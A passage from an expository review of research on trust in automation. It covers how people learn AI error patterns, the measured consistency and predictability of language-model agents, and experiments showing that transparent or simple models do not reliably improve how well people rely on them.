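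Operators can correct for a constant error more easily than for a variable one. If a pump always delivers 20% less than its setting, an operator who wants 100 litres can set it to 125. If another pump is wrong by up to 5%, sometimes high and sometimes low, no fixed correction will help, and the operator can only watch for errors. A sharp loss of trust in the second pump may therefore be good calibration, because although its error is smaller, the pump is less useful to the operator than its average error suggests.

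The experimental evidence is weaker than its frequent citation implies. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one replication, which Jieun Lee and colleagues carried out in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant. It is recorded as "failed" because the patterns in the new data were inconsistent with the original ones. Other work on process-control tasks suggests that the type of failure has a fairly small effect on trust, and that people attend more to whether a failure threatens something critical. The argument about the two pumps doesn't depend on these experiments, because it concerns what an operator can correct, but how operators feel about each pump is less certain.

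### Which patterns of failure can people learn?

People have to discover the pattern in a system's faults before they can exploit it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which patterns people discover. They describe a system's failures by its error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Both complex programs and short rules can have simple or complicated error boundaries.

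An error boundary is parsimonious if someone can state it briefly. "Wrong about older patients with high blood pressure" is one condition with two parts. Adding "and about younger patients with low blood pressure" makes the boundary less parsimonious because it now takes two such conditions to state. The boundary is stochastic if the statement is only mostly true, for instance if the system is right about one in ten of those older patients.

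In the experiment, 25 online workers per condition played a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective, and the worker could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. At these rates, accepting made money on average only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't use expertise about the objects and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

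One worker's record shows that even a simple boundary can be hard to learn. Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles and learned to override on those too. The worker treated all small circles alike only after another mistake with a small red one. They made many more wrong decisions before round 45 than after it.

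Workers as a group scored higher when describing Marvin's failures took one two-part condition (red squares, for example) than when it took two (red squares and small circles). Scores also generally fell as the number of visible features increased. This may be because both changes increase the number of possible failure patterns. If objects have three features with two values each, there are 12 possible two-part conditions and 66 possible pairs of them. With five features, there are 40 conditions and 780 pairs.

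Bansal and colleagues also found that consistent boundaries were easier to learn than stochastic ones. In this game, a stochastic boundary would do harm mostly by making the rule harder to learn. If Marvin were right about one small circle in ten, accepting its recommendations on small circles would still lose an average of 14 cents each time, so the best policy would not change. But a worker who accepted one and saw that Marvin was right might well abandon a rule that was almost perfect.

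The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which may also have removed some who found the boundary hardest to learn. A larger limitation here is that they chose Marvin's errors themselves. The experiment shows that people learn simple and consistent error boundaries more easily, but not whether weaker systems have such boundaries. The paper gives reasons on both sides. Using more features may make an AI more accurate but its errors harder to learn. A simple model, however, may get cases near its dividing line wrong in order to keep the line simple. This makes its errors less consistent, so a simpler algorithm can have a more stochastic error boundary than a complicated one.

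Errors can also look random because the person and the system have different information. A doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed medicine, while the AI has data on the latest trend in the patient's test results. Simplifying the algorithm helps only if the simpler version relies on information that the doctor can see too.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a study from a research programme on explainable AI (XAI), used a more realistic task. The researchers planted failures in AIs that fought battles in a computer game. One AI would stop attacking and just walk towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and its own side had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the AI better performed better. They made better choices about when to switch it on and could work around its weakness, for instance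 by luring enemies out of the bottom left quarter.

The review also suggests that "a simpler, more consistent, and less capable AI" may make a better partner than a complex, more capable one. Lee and See wrote nearly the same sentence, but the study supports only the narrower claim that participants coped because the AI's failure was regular. The planted fault is a single two-part condition, like the easier boundaries in Marvin's game, and planting it did not make the AI simpler.

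The more accurate a system is, the fewer failures its users have to learn from. A user who needs to see ten failures to work out the pattern needs about 40 cases from a system that is wrong one time in four, and about 1,000 from one that is wrong one time in a hundred. As an extreme case from ordinary software, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused trouble, on average, about once in 5,000 years. Hardly any user could learn to foresee such a fault, but a hundred of them together would add only one failure in 50 years, so a user has little to gain from foreseeing them.

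### How steady are current AI agents?

The best-known claim that capability and predictability conflict in language models comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues. They reported that larger and more heavily trained models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families could solve harder problems than their predecessors but still made mistakes on easy ones, so no level of difficulty was low enough to be safe. The early models had often avoided questions, while the later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers. The study is now dated, since its models are from 2023 or before, but part of the pattern has lasted. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged". These systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet have trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from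 basic errors in a long piece of work. Such failures are hard to foresee for people who expect a system that succeeds on a hard question to succeed on an easier one.

More recent measurements cover AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, excluding 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

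They scored the results with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task give the same result, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
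| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are |

The measure of consistent results separates predictability from accuracy. It averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always completes the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40. Another agent scores 0.04 if it succeeds on three of five attempts at every task. Both succeed on 60% of attempts, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to give it.

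Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, improved only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents, including those using the newest models, often solved a task on some attempts but not others. The overall gain was small partly because most agents already coped well with failing tools and changed formats, which left those scores little room to rise. The average also leaves out safety, and the most capable models broke the fewest rules.

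Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have several ways of solving a task. When they averaged their measures by type of model, however, the larger models were more reliable. A small model can also score high on consistency by failing every time, which is probably why some agents were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks than on its easier ones. Consistent failure helps a user decide what not to delegate, but it doesn't get the task done.

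For the predictability metrics, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then compared the rating with the result. This doesn't measure whether users can foresee what the agent will do, which is what Lee and See's suggestion requires. Because the agent gives its rating only after finishing, the rating can help someone decide whether to check the work but not whether to delegate it. By then, an airline agent may already have issued a refund.

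The ratings were weak even as a warning signal. Recent models had become better calibrated, but not reliably better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the user find the 30% that failed. In the terms used earlier for a driver's trust, such ratings have good calibration but no resolution. On τ-bench, choosing tasks by stated confidence was no better than choosing at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These comparisons between models are rough, because they rest on 26 tasks and one way of running the agents on each benchmark.

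### Do bigger models make worse errors?

In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti argues for a sharper version of the claim, that bigger language models are less reliable because their errors lead to further errors. A model bases each piece of its answer on what it has already written, so once it has made up a fact, it continues from that fact. The study compared models of different sizes from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families on questions that call for long factual answers. It measured the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise in that share by the end.

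The rise was much steeper in the larger models, with increases of up to 39 times between the smaller and larger models of a family. The figures for four Qwen3 models on LongFact++, one of the three benchmarks, illustrate this. The final share can be calculated from the starting share and the relative rise.

| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported claims at the end | Supported claims overall |
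|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 75.2% |

The largest model deteriorates most but is still the most accurate at the end. Relative rises also exaggerate the contrast, because a model that starts badly has little room to get worse. The 39-fold figure apparently compares a rise of 229.6% in Qwen3-32B with one of 5.8% in Qwen3-1.7B, on a different benchmark. The smaller model began that test with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so that share could not have risen by more than about 11%. The title's claim that reliability scales inversely is therefore misleading if reliability means how often a model is right. Larger models mostly gave better-supported answers overall, but on questions about things that real chatbot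 users had mentioned, 37.1% of Qwen3-32B's claims were supported, compared with 42.3% of Qwen3-14B's.

Because of this snowballing, a reader who checks the opening of a long answer and finds it correct learns less about the rest when a larger model wrote it. On LongFact++, an unsupported claim made another more likely to follow, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. A common automatic check, which looks for disagreement between several answers to the same question, also gave a signal about 30% weaker for the later errors in a run than for the first. But the pattern is fairly simple. Later claims deserve more suspicion, especially after a mistake, and readers might learn that more easily than they would learn a small model's scattered errors. Chakrabarti did not test readers, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters.

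Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present evidence in the other direction in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They gave 46 models instructions whose results a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They then expanded each of the 541 instructions into a group of ten by rewording it, adding a harmless extra requirement or changing a detail. A model passed a group only if it followed all ten versions.

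GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions and passed 78.4% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. To pass a group, a model had to follow the original instruction and all nine variations. Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%, a relative drop of 61.8%. A user who sees GPT-5 follow the original instruction can therefore expect it to follow all nine variations about 82% of the time, compared with 38% for Qwen3-0.6B. Success on the original instruction is a much better guide to what the larger model will do next. Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. For example, Qwen3-14B passed more groups than Qwen3-32B, although it was less accurate on the original instructions.

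This result conflicts with the high consistency of small agents partly because the two measures are scored differently. Dong and colleagues give credit only for consistent success, so a model that fails all ten versions of an instruction scores zero on it, no matter how predictable the failure is. Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure gives the same model full marks. A user deciding which tasks to hand over benefits when a model succeeds consistently and also when it fails consistently, and neither score fully measures that benefit.

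The models predicted their own failures no better in this study than on τ-bench. Dong and colleagues asked two mid-sized models how confident they were of following an instruction. The ratings distinguished success from failure with scores of 0.55 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A simple statistical test of the models' internal states, which ordinary users cannot see, scored 0.76 for both.

### A tendency that designers can change

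Greater capability does not always make a system harder to predict, and developers have improved capability and predictability together. LLaMA-3.3-70B passed 71.0% of the instruction groups, against 57.1% for its predecessor LLaMA-3.1-70B, which is the same size, and it was also the most accurate of the open models on the original instructions. But a model's accuracy does not determine its consistency, since Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models for accuracy and 7th for passing groups. In older automation, more capable systems did tend to be harder to predict, but much of that tendency came from designers adding functions as modes that could change without the operator noticing. In language models, the effect of capability depends on how predictability is measured. Larger models are often less consistent from run to run and deteriorate faster within a long answer, but they hold up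 better when someone rewords the question.

Dong and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on groups of similar instructions, and its share of passed groups rose above 45%. The same amount of training on general instructions slightly lowered it. In another method, a model produces several answers and a program picks one that meets the requirements. With three answers to choose from, the small Qwen3-4B outperformed LLaMA-3.3-70B. This works for word counts and formats, which a program can check, but would be much harder for legal advice. Chakrabarti reduced snowballing errors by using a stronger model to adjust the choice of words during writing, which removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims. In these cases the designer made the system more complicated to make it steadier.

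Limiting what a system can do may help more than limiting how it works. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction did little harm to most of the leading models on τ-bench but caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. They attribute this to the airline agent in τ-bench having only a few valid actions, so that a slight misreading often leads to the same booking change. In GAIA's open-web tasks, the same misreading can start a completely different search. A designer could therefore restrict a very capable model to a narrow set of actions and get some of the predictability that Lee and See hoped for from a simpler algorithm. The whole system would be less capable only in that it could do fewer things.

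Predictability also depends on the user. Zhao applies to language models the old software engineering principle that the probability of failure depends on how often each kind of request comes up in use. The same program can therefore fail often for one person and rarely for another. An accountant who asks a large model for the same three kinds of summary every week may soon learn where it goes wrong. A student who asks it about everything may never find out, so a single score for the model's predictability would be wrong for at least one of them.

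*Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect people who work with AI. So a designer considering a weaker model because its failures seem easier to predict would have to test this with the intended users. One way would be to show them how each model handled a sample of their own tasks, then ask them to predict which new tasks each would get wrong.

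## Do people rely more appropriately on a system they can understand?

Even when a system fails in a regular way, its users have to notice the pattern and act on it. Lee and See expected this to be easier with a simple system, because people who know how a system works can judge whether it suits the situation. Since 2018, several research groups have tested this idea by giving people simple or complex models, or the same model with its workings shown or hidden. People usually understood the simple or visible models better, but this did not usually lead them to rely on the models more appropriately, and in several experiments their reliance was less appropriate.

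### How often people follow a system, and in which cases

Many studies report acceptance, which is how often or how closely people follow a system's advice, but not whether they follow it in the right cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two by comparing real users with a perfectly rational user who has the same information. Part of the real users' shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely overall, and part is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

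Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is right in 80 of 100 cases. A rational user who could tell which 20 answers are wrong would get all 100 cases right. A real user who rejects 30 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones gets only 60 right. Anyone who rejects 40 answers must reject at least 20 right ones, and so can get at most 80 cases right. The real user therefore loses 20 cases by rejecting too many answers (reliance loss) and another 20 by rejecting right answers in place of wrong ones (discrimination loss).

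A manager could reduce the reliance loss just by telling staff to follow the system more often. Reducing the discrimination loss requires staff to know more about when the system is wrong, which is what Lee and See wanted trustable automation to teach them.

### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the most thorough test, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They conducted four experiments with 3,800 online workers and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a statistical model.

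The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two of these facts or all eight, with its formula either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it valued a one-bathroom apartment of 540 square feet at $630,000.

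After ten practice apartments, for which they learned the real prices, participants moved on to twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price. For the practice apartments and the first ten new ones, the researchers chose cases in which both models gave the same prediction to the nearest $100,000. Only the presentation of the model differed between groups, so any difference in behaviour had to come from that. The version published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

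| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own price and model's prediction | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

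Participants who saw the short formula guessed the model's output with 36% less error than those who had the same two-feature model with its formula hidden. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, and their own prices were no more accurate. Showing people the eight-feature formula didn't even help them predict the model.

The model's predictions for these ten apartments missed the real prices by less than $185,000 on average, and every group would have done better by copying them. Participants who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in their model than those with the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. This difference in confidence did not reappear reliably in the second experiment.

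The last two apartments tested whether participants could recognise a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula priced it at $1,516,000, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no real price, but they were confident that the formula overpriced it. They had left open which group would do better, but privately expected that seeing the formula would help people catch the mistake.

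Instead, participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who couldn't. The effect was small, with visibility accounting for just under 1% of the variation between participants. In the second experiment, 750 new participants priced the same apartments with all prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the United States, and the effect was larger, at about 3%. Participants with the short, visible formula again guessed the model's output more accurately, to within $12,000 on average against $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups, and again did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments.

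### Why seeing the formula hid the mistake

To correct a model, a person needs to know both what it will predict and what the right answer is. A visible formula directly helps only with the first. A participant could work out that the formula would add $1,050,000 for three bathrooms without considering whether anyone would want that many in a one-bedroom apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons why seeing the formula might have made people less likely to think of that question. One was information overload, since the figures on the screen may have drawn attention away from the apartment itself. The other was anchoring, the tendency for a number in view to pull later estimates towards it. When participants set their own price, their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could see the formula had correctly guessed a high number. Those who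 couldn't had guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they saw a lower number. If so, their better corrections came partly from misunderstanding the model.

In the third experiment, 999 participants priced all twelve apartments themselves before they heard about the model. This changed the number they had in view and made them look closely at each apartment first. Participants who could see the model's formula then corrected the model about as well as those who couldn't, which fits both explanations.

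The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, was designed to separate these explanations. It used only the two-feature model and didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. Half the participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the message, participants shown the formula stayed closer to the inflated predictions, as before, by roughly a third of a standard deviation for each of two odd apartments. Anchoring on the guess therefore can't be the whole explanation. The message moved people away from the inflated predictions by a similar amount, and among those who saw it, showing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

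These results fit the overload explanation but do not prove it. The message told people what they needed to notice, so it would have helped anyone who had missed it, for whatever reason. The researchers also did not measure what people looked at. "Overload" is a strong word for a three-number formula, although participants also had eight facts about the apartment to read. The visible eight-feature formula, which put the most figures on the screen, had the worst averages in the table above, but the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data.

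The experiments also gave participants little chance to learn. No practice apartment had one bedroom and several bathrooms, and participants never found out what the unusual apartments were worth. The workers in Marvin's assembly-line game, by contrast, could learn from their losses. Apartment buyers, or agents who had seen a few such mistakes, might have used the formula better.

The researchers themselves made good use of the visible formula. They read it, saw that it put far too much value on extra bathrooms, and designed the odd apartments around that fault. They remark that this would have been harder with a hidden model. They had time to study the formula and were looking for faults in it. A visible model may be more useful to someone who inspects it in advance than to users who are busy with a case. The inspector can then warn users about cases the model is likely to get wrong, such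 as one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms.

### When a method looks too simple

Users may also lose respect for a simple system. In *The risk of algorithm transparency*, Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice from algorithms of different complexity. In one experiment, detailed in an earlier version of the paper (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021), 509 online workers forecast demand for ten products. For each product, they saw a chart of sales in ten past periods, made a forecast, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own.

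One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecast. A second group learned that the algorithm averaged the ten past periods. A third received an explanation of a neural network, a model that learns its calculations from examples, in this case 100,000 sales histories. All three groups received the same number as advice. The researchers measured acceptance by the weight on advice, which is how far people moved from their first forecast towards the algorithm's, as a percentage of the gap between the two. Someone who began at 800, received the advice 1,000 and ended at 900 gave it 50% weight.

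| | Method hidden | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecast | 111 units | 135 units | 107 units |

People who understood the method best used it least. Their final forecasts had 21% more error than those of people who knew nothing about the method. The algorithm's own error was only 66 units. The small difference in accuracy between the neural-network group and the hidden-method group could be due to chance.

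The researchers attribute this to people expecting an algorithm to do something sophisticated and feeling let down when it only takes an average. After the task, participants rated whether the method's complexity suited the job, from 1 (much too simple) through 4 (appropriate) to 7 (much too complex). For each point below 4, the weight participants put on advice was about 15 percentage points lower. Above 4, the rating made no clear difference. Lehmann and colleagues call this pattern a plateau because acceptance rises until the method seems complex enough and then stays level. Once they accounted for the ratings, it no longer mattered which method a participant had seen.

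Participants gave these ratings after making their forecasts, so some may have justified ignoring the method by calling it too simple. Their doubts may also have been more reasonable than the results suggest. The average was the best possible forecast because the researchers had generated demand with no trend or seasonal pattern, but participants could not establish that from ten points on a chart. A participant who suspected a trend had good reason to discount an average, and might have hoped that a neural network would detect the trend.

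Other tests by the same team gave similar results. In *Keep It Mystic?* (2020), Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues found that explaining a simple, optimal forecasting method helped people understand it but made them use it less and perform worse. The 2021 version also reports a test with 450 students, about 95% of whom said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. The students chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from a method that ranked parts by value per unit of weight. Those who received an explanation of the method followed its advice less often than those who didn't, although the advice was optimal.

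In all these experiments, following the advice was the best policy, so lower acceptance was a mistake and a clear case of disuse. The experiments measure reliance loss, but they don't test whether people who understood the average would have been better at spotting a bad forecast, because there were no forecasts they should have rejected.

### Overruling a method that seems clear

People may also overrule a method because they think they can do the task themselves. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, asked people to run an imaginary bread shop, ordering loaves each day before knowing demand. For 30 days, they could replace their order with an algorithm's suggestion. The suggestions ended up within about 3% of the best possible order.

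Participants who received only general information about the algorithm took its suggestion on 45.2% of days. Those who also saw its calculation step by step took it on 39.9% of days, a difference that may be due to chance. People who saw both the calculation and the reasons for it took the suggestion on only 35.7% of days. Reasons alone did not reduce acceptance, so the calculation seems to have been responsible. Altintas and colleagues call this effect "computational overconfidence" because people who saw the steps seemed to believe they could work out a better order. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and on average people would have made about 10% more profit by always following it.

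The bread shop results also show why researchers shouldn't use trust ratings to measure reliance. When demand varied a lot, people took the algorithm's suggestions on 48.3% of days, compared with 37.5% when demand was steady. Yet they rated their trust in it lower afterwards, at 3.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.82. People who couldn't predict demand themselves apparently relied on the algorithm even though they had seen it get demand wrong.

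*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar problem at Tapestry, the company that owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown's account for MIT's business school, explains that the company made half of the decisions in the study with recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it used a machine-learning model that drew on 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays.

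When allocators felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the simple average, although the two performed about equally well. Where the two models were equally good, overruling the simple average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue. These outcomes are better evidence about appropriate reliance than acceptance figures alone, because they show that the allocators' changes to the simple model's recommendations did harm on balance. They don't show whether the allocators were right to question the machine-learning model less, since some of its recommendations must have been wrong too.

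DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision makers, and concluded that "overconfident troubleshooting" was part of the explanation. When the simple average produces a surprising recommendation, an allocator looks for the reason. Because the rule is plain, the allocator can come up with an explanation of how the sales figures led to the number, and may decide that the number is wrong. For instance, an allocator might notice that a rainy week had reduced sales and send more stock to make up for it. The rain may have kept customers away, but the allocator still doesn't know how much to add, or whether anything else raised sales in the same three weeks. The allocators could not come up with such explanations for the machine-learning model, so they were more likely to leave its recommendations unchanged.

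The allocators could trace a decision back to the point where they disagreed with it, as Bainbridge wanted operators to do. This gave them the confidence to overrule the decision but didn't ensure that they were right to do so.

A serious complication in the comparison is that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the interviews suggested that this reassured them. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of the colleagues' involvement and a model nobody could interrogate. They can't say how much each contributed, because no group used a simple model that colleagues had helped to build or a complex one that they hadn't. The models also used different data, so one may have given more believable recommendations in particular shops even with similar results overall.

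Little's managers, who rejected models they didn't understand, were deciding whether to use a model at all. Tapestry's allocators, like the participants in the laboratory experiments, already had a model and were deciding how far to follow it, so the two cases don't necessarily conflict. Seeing how a model works might make people more willing to adopt it but less willing to follow it once they have it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that willingness to adopt could still favour simple models, though they did not test whether people would be more willing to adopt theirs. Their short, visible formula reduced pricing errors by about 30% compared with having no model, as much as any other version did, so a company whose staff would accept only that version would be better off with it than with nothing.

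### Following a visible model too far

So far, except with the unusual apartments, the main danger of understanding a model has been that people follow it too little. In a workshop paper, *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) found the opposite danger, that people follow it too much. They compared the decisions people made using a black-box model with those made using an interpretable one, whose workings a person can follow directly.

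Skirzynski and colleagues improved on earlier work mainly by defining overreliance more strictly. A person who changes their mind after seeing a model's answer may be right to do so, particularly if they knew little beforehand. The researchers therefore worked out how much a rational person with the same prior beliefs and information would have relied on the model, and counted any reliance beyond that as overreliance. By this standard, interpretable models could lead people to rely on them too much, and the amount of overreliance differed between models that an expert would consider equally interpretable.

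A companion study by the same researchers, *What do we even know about interpretability?*, shows how much can depend on presentation. They wrote a single model in two forms that always give the same answer. One was a score function, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold. The other was a logical rule, which joins conditions with "and" and "or". For example, a bank might give an application one point for a missed payment, one for a recent change of address and two for an earlier bankruptcy, and reject it at two points or more. The logical version would reject anyone with an earlier bankruptcy, or with both a missed payment and a recent change of address.

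People relied more on the score function, and their mistakes with it were more costly. When the researchers replaced its whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the logical rule. For the bank, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.3 points would lead to the same rejections as 1, 1 and 2. The whole numbers seem to have encouraged people to accept the result without examining it.

A method that looked simple gained acceptance here but lost it in the forecasting experiment, and nobody has tested why. People may compare a method with what they think the job requires. A sum of points may look like a proper way to assess an applicant, while an average may look like something a forecaster could have read off the chart. A designer can't assume that showing people a method will change acceptance in a particular direction. Altintas and colleagues also cite earlier studies of deception detection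 and medical diagnosis in which more transparency increased reliance.

The evidence on discrimination is more consistent, though there is less of it. Seeing a model's formula made people worse at correcting its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, but made no difference when they had already priced the apartment themselves or read a warning. Skirzynski and colleagues concluded that making models transparent is not enough to promote appropriate reliance and is currently counterproductive. That conclusion is broad for evidence from short tasks with a few small models, but none of these experiments provides evidence that users of a visible model will catch more of its mistakes.

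### What the experiments held constant

Lee and See's suggestion concerns a simpler system that is also less capable. These experiments mostly kept capability the same.

| Study | What differed between groups | The system's capability | Could people show that they recognised bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Number of features, visibility of the formula | Same predictions for nearly all apartments | Yes, on one or two odd apartments |
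| Haubitz and colleagues | Description of the method | Identical advice | No, following was always best |
| Altintas and colleagues | Explanation of the algorithm | Same algorithm | Hardly, as the advice was nearly optimal |
| DeStefano and colleagues | Algorithm, data and colleagues' involvement | Similar overall performance | Only indirectly, through sales and stock |
| Skirzynski and colleagues, companion study | Score or logical rule | Identical model | Yes, through the cost of errors |

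Holding capability constant isolates the effect of understanding, and the results are discouraging for Lee and See's suggestion. If people gain nothing from understanding a system that is as accurate as the alternative, they are unlikely to gain enough from understanding a less accurate one to make up for the lost accuracy.

In the apartment experiments, the simple and complex models made the same mistakes. This made the comparison clean, but it also ruled out one way in which simplicity could help. A simpler algorithm might make mistakes that people recognise more easily, even if they never see its formula. For example, a navigation device that always chooses main roads will fail in places that most drivers can name. Neither Kong and colleagues' comparison of two language models nor Marvin's game tested this.

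### An experiment on the whole trade-off

A full test would compare two real systems for the same job, a complex one that performs better and a simple one that users can follow. Two further groups would show where any difference came from. With the accuracies from the driving example, the four systems could be:

| System | Accuracy alone | What users see |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 92% | Output only |
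| Complex, weakened | 85% | Output only |
| Simple, hidden | 85% | Output only |
| Simple, visible | 85% | Output and method |

Comparing the complex system with the simple, visible one would test Lee and See's suggestion directly. The other systems would help explain any difference between those two. Comparing the complex system with a weakened version, for example one trained on less data, would show the effect of losing capability. Comparing the weakened system with the simple, hidden one would show whether a simple algorithm's mistakes are easier to recognise at the same accuracy. Comparing the hidden and visible versions of the simple system would show what people gain or lose by seeing the method. A fifth group without any system would show whether people need one to do the job.

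For better reliance to make up for a simpler system's lower accuracy, participants would have to know something the system doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people made predictions with a machine-learning model, and found that even a perfectly rational user could have done only marginally better than by sticking to the best fixed policy. In a task like that, nobody can rely on a system well enough to make up for several points of lost accuracy. Shop allocators who know about a local festival, or doctors who have spoken to the patient, have more to contribute than online workers given the same eight facts as the model.

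Users would also need time and feedback. In 100 cases, a user would see about 15 mistakes by the simple systems and only 8 by the complex one, and would need to find out afterwards which outputs had been wrong. The researchers would record the final result, how many bad outputs people rejected, and how many good ones they rejected by mistake. Without the two rejection rates, the researchers couldn't tell a team that did well by blindly following a good system from one that had learned when to override it.

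The experiment would have to be large. In the driving example, a vigilant driver reached 95.8% with the simple device, against 92% with the complex one. Researchers would need about 620 decisions with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. If the true results were 93% and 92%, they would need nearly 11,000 with each. These figures treat every decision as independent, but each person makes many, so the real numbers would be higher.

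Repeating the comparison with simple systems of 90%, 85% and 80% accuracy would show how much capability a designer could give up before the team did worse. Lee and See did not give this figure. Before choosing a system, a company with records of past cases and their outcomes could run a small version of the comparison by having its staff work through the same cases with each system.

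## Do people supervise a highly reliable system less well?

A less capable system might help keep its user alert because it fails more often, even if its workings are no easier to follow. By this argument, a complex system trained on too little data would help as much as a simple rule if it failed often enough.

### How reliability can reduce checking

A navigation system that almost never picks a bad route gives the driver few failures to notice. After many trips with nothing wrong, the driver looks at the road signs less often. Some bad routes then pass unnoticed, so the system seems more reliable than it is, and the driver trusts it more and checks it less. The driver isn't looking at the signs when the system sends the car towards a closed bridge.

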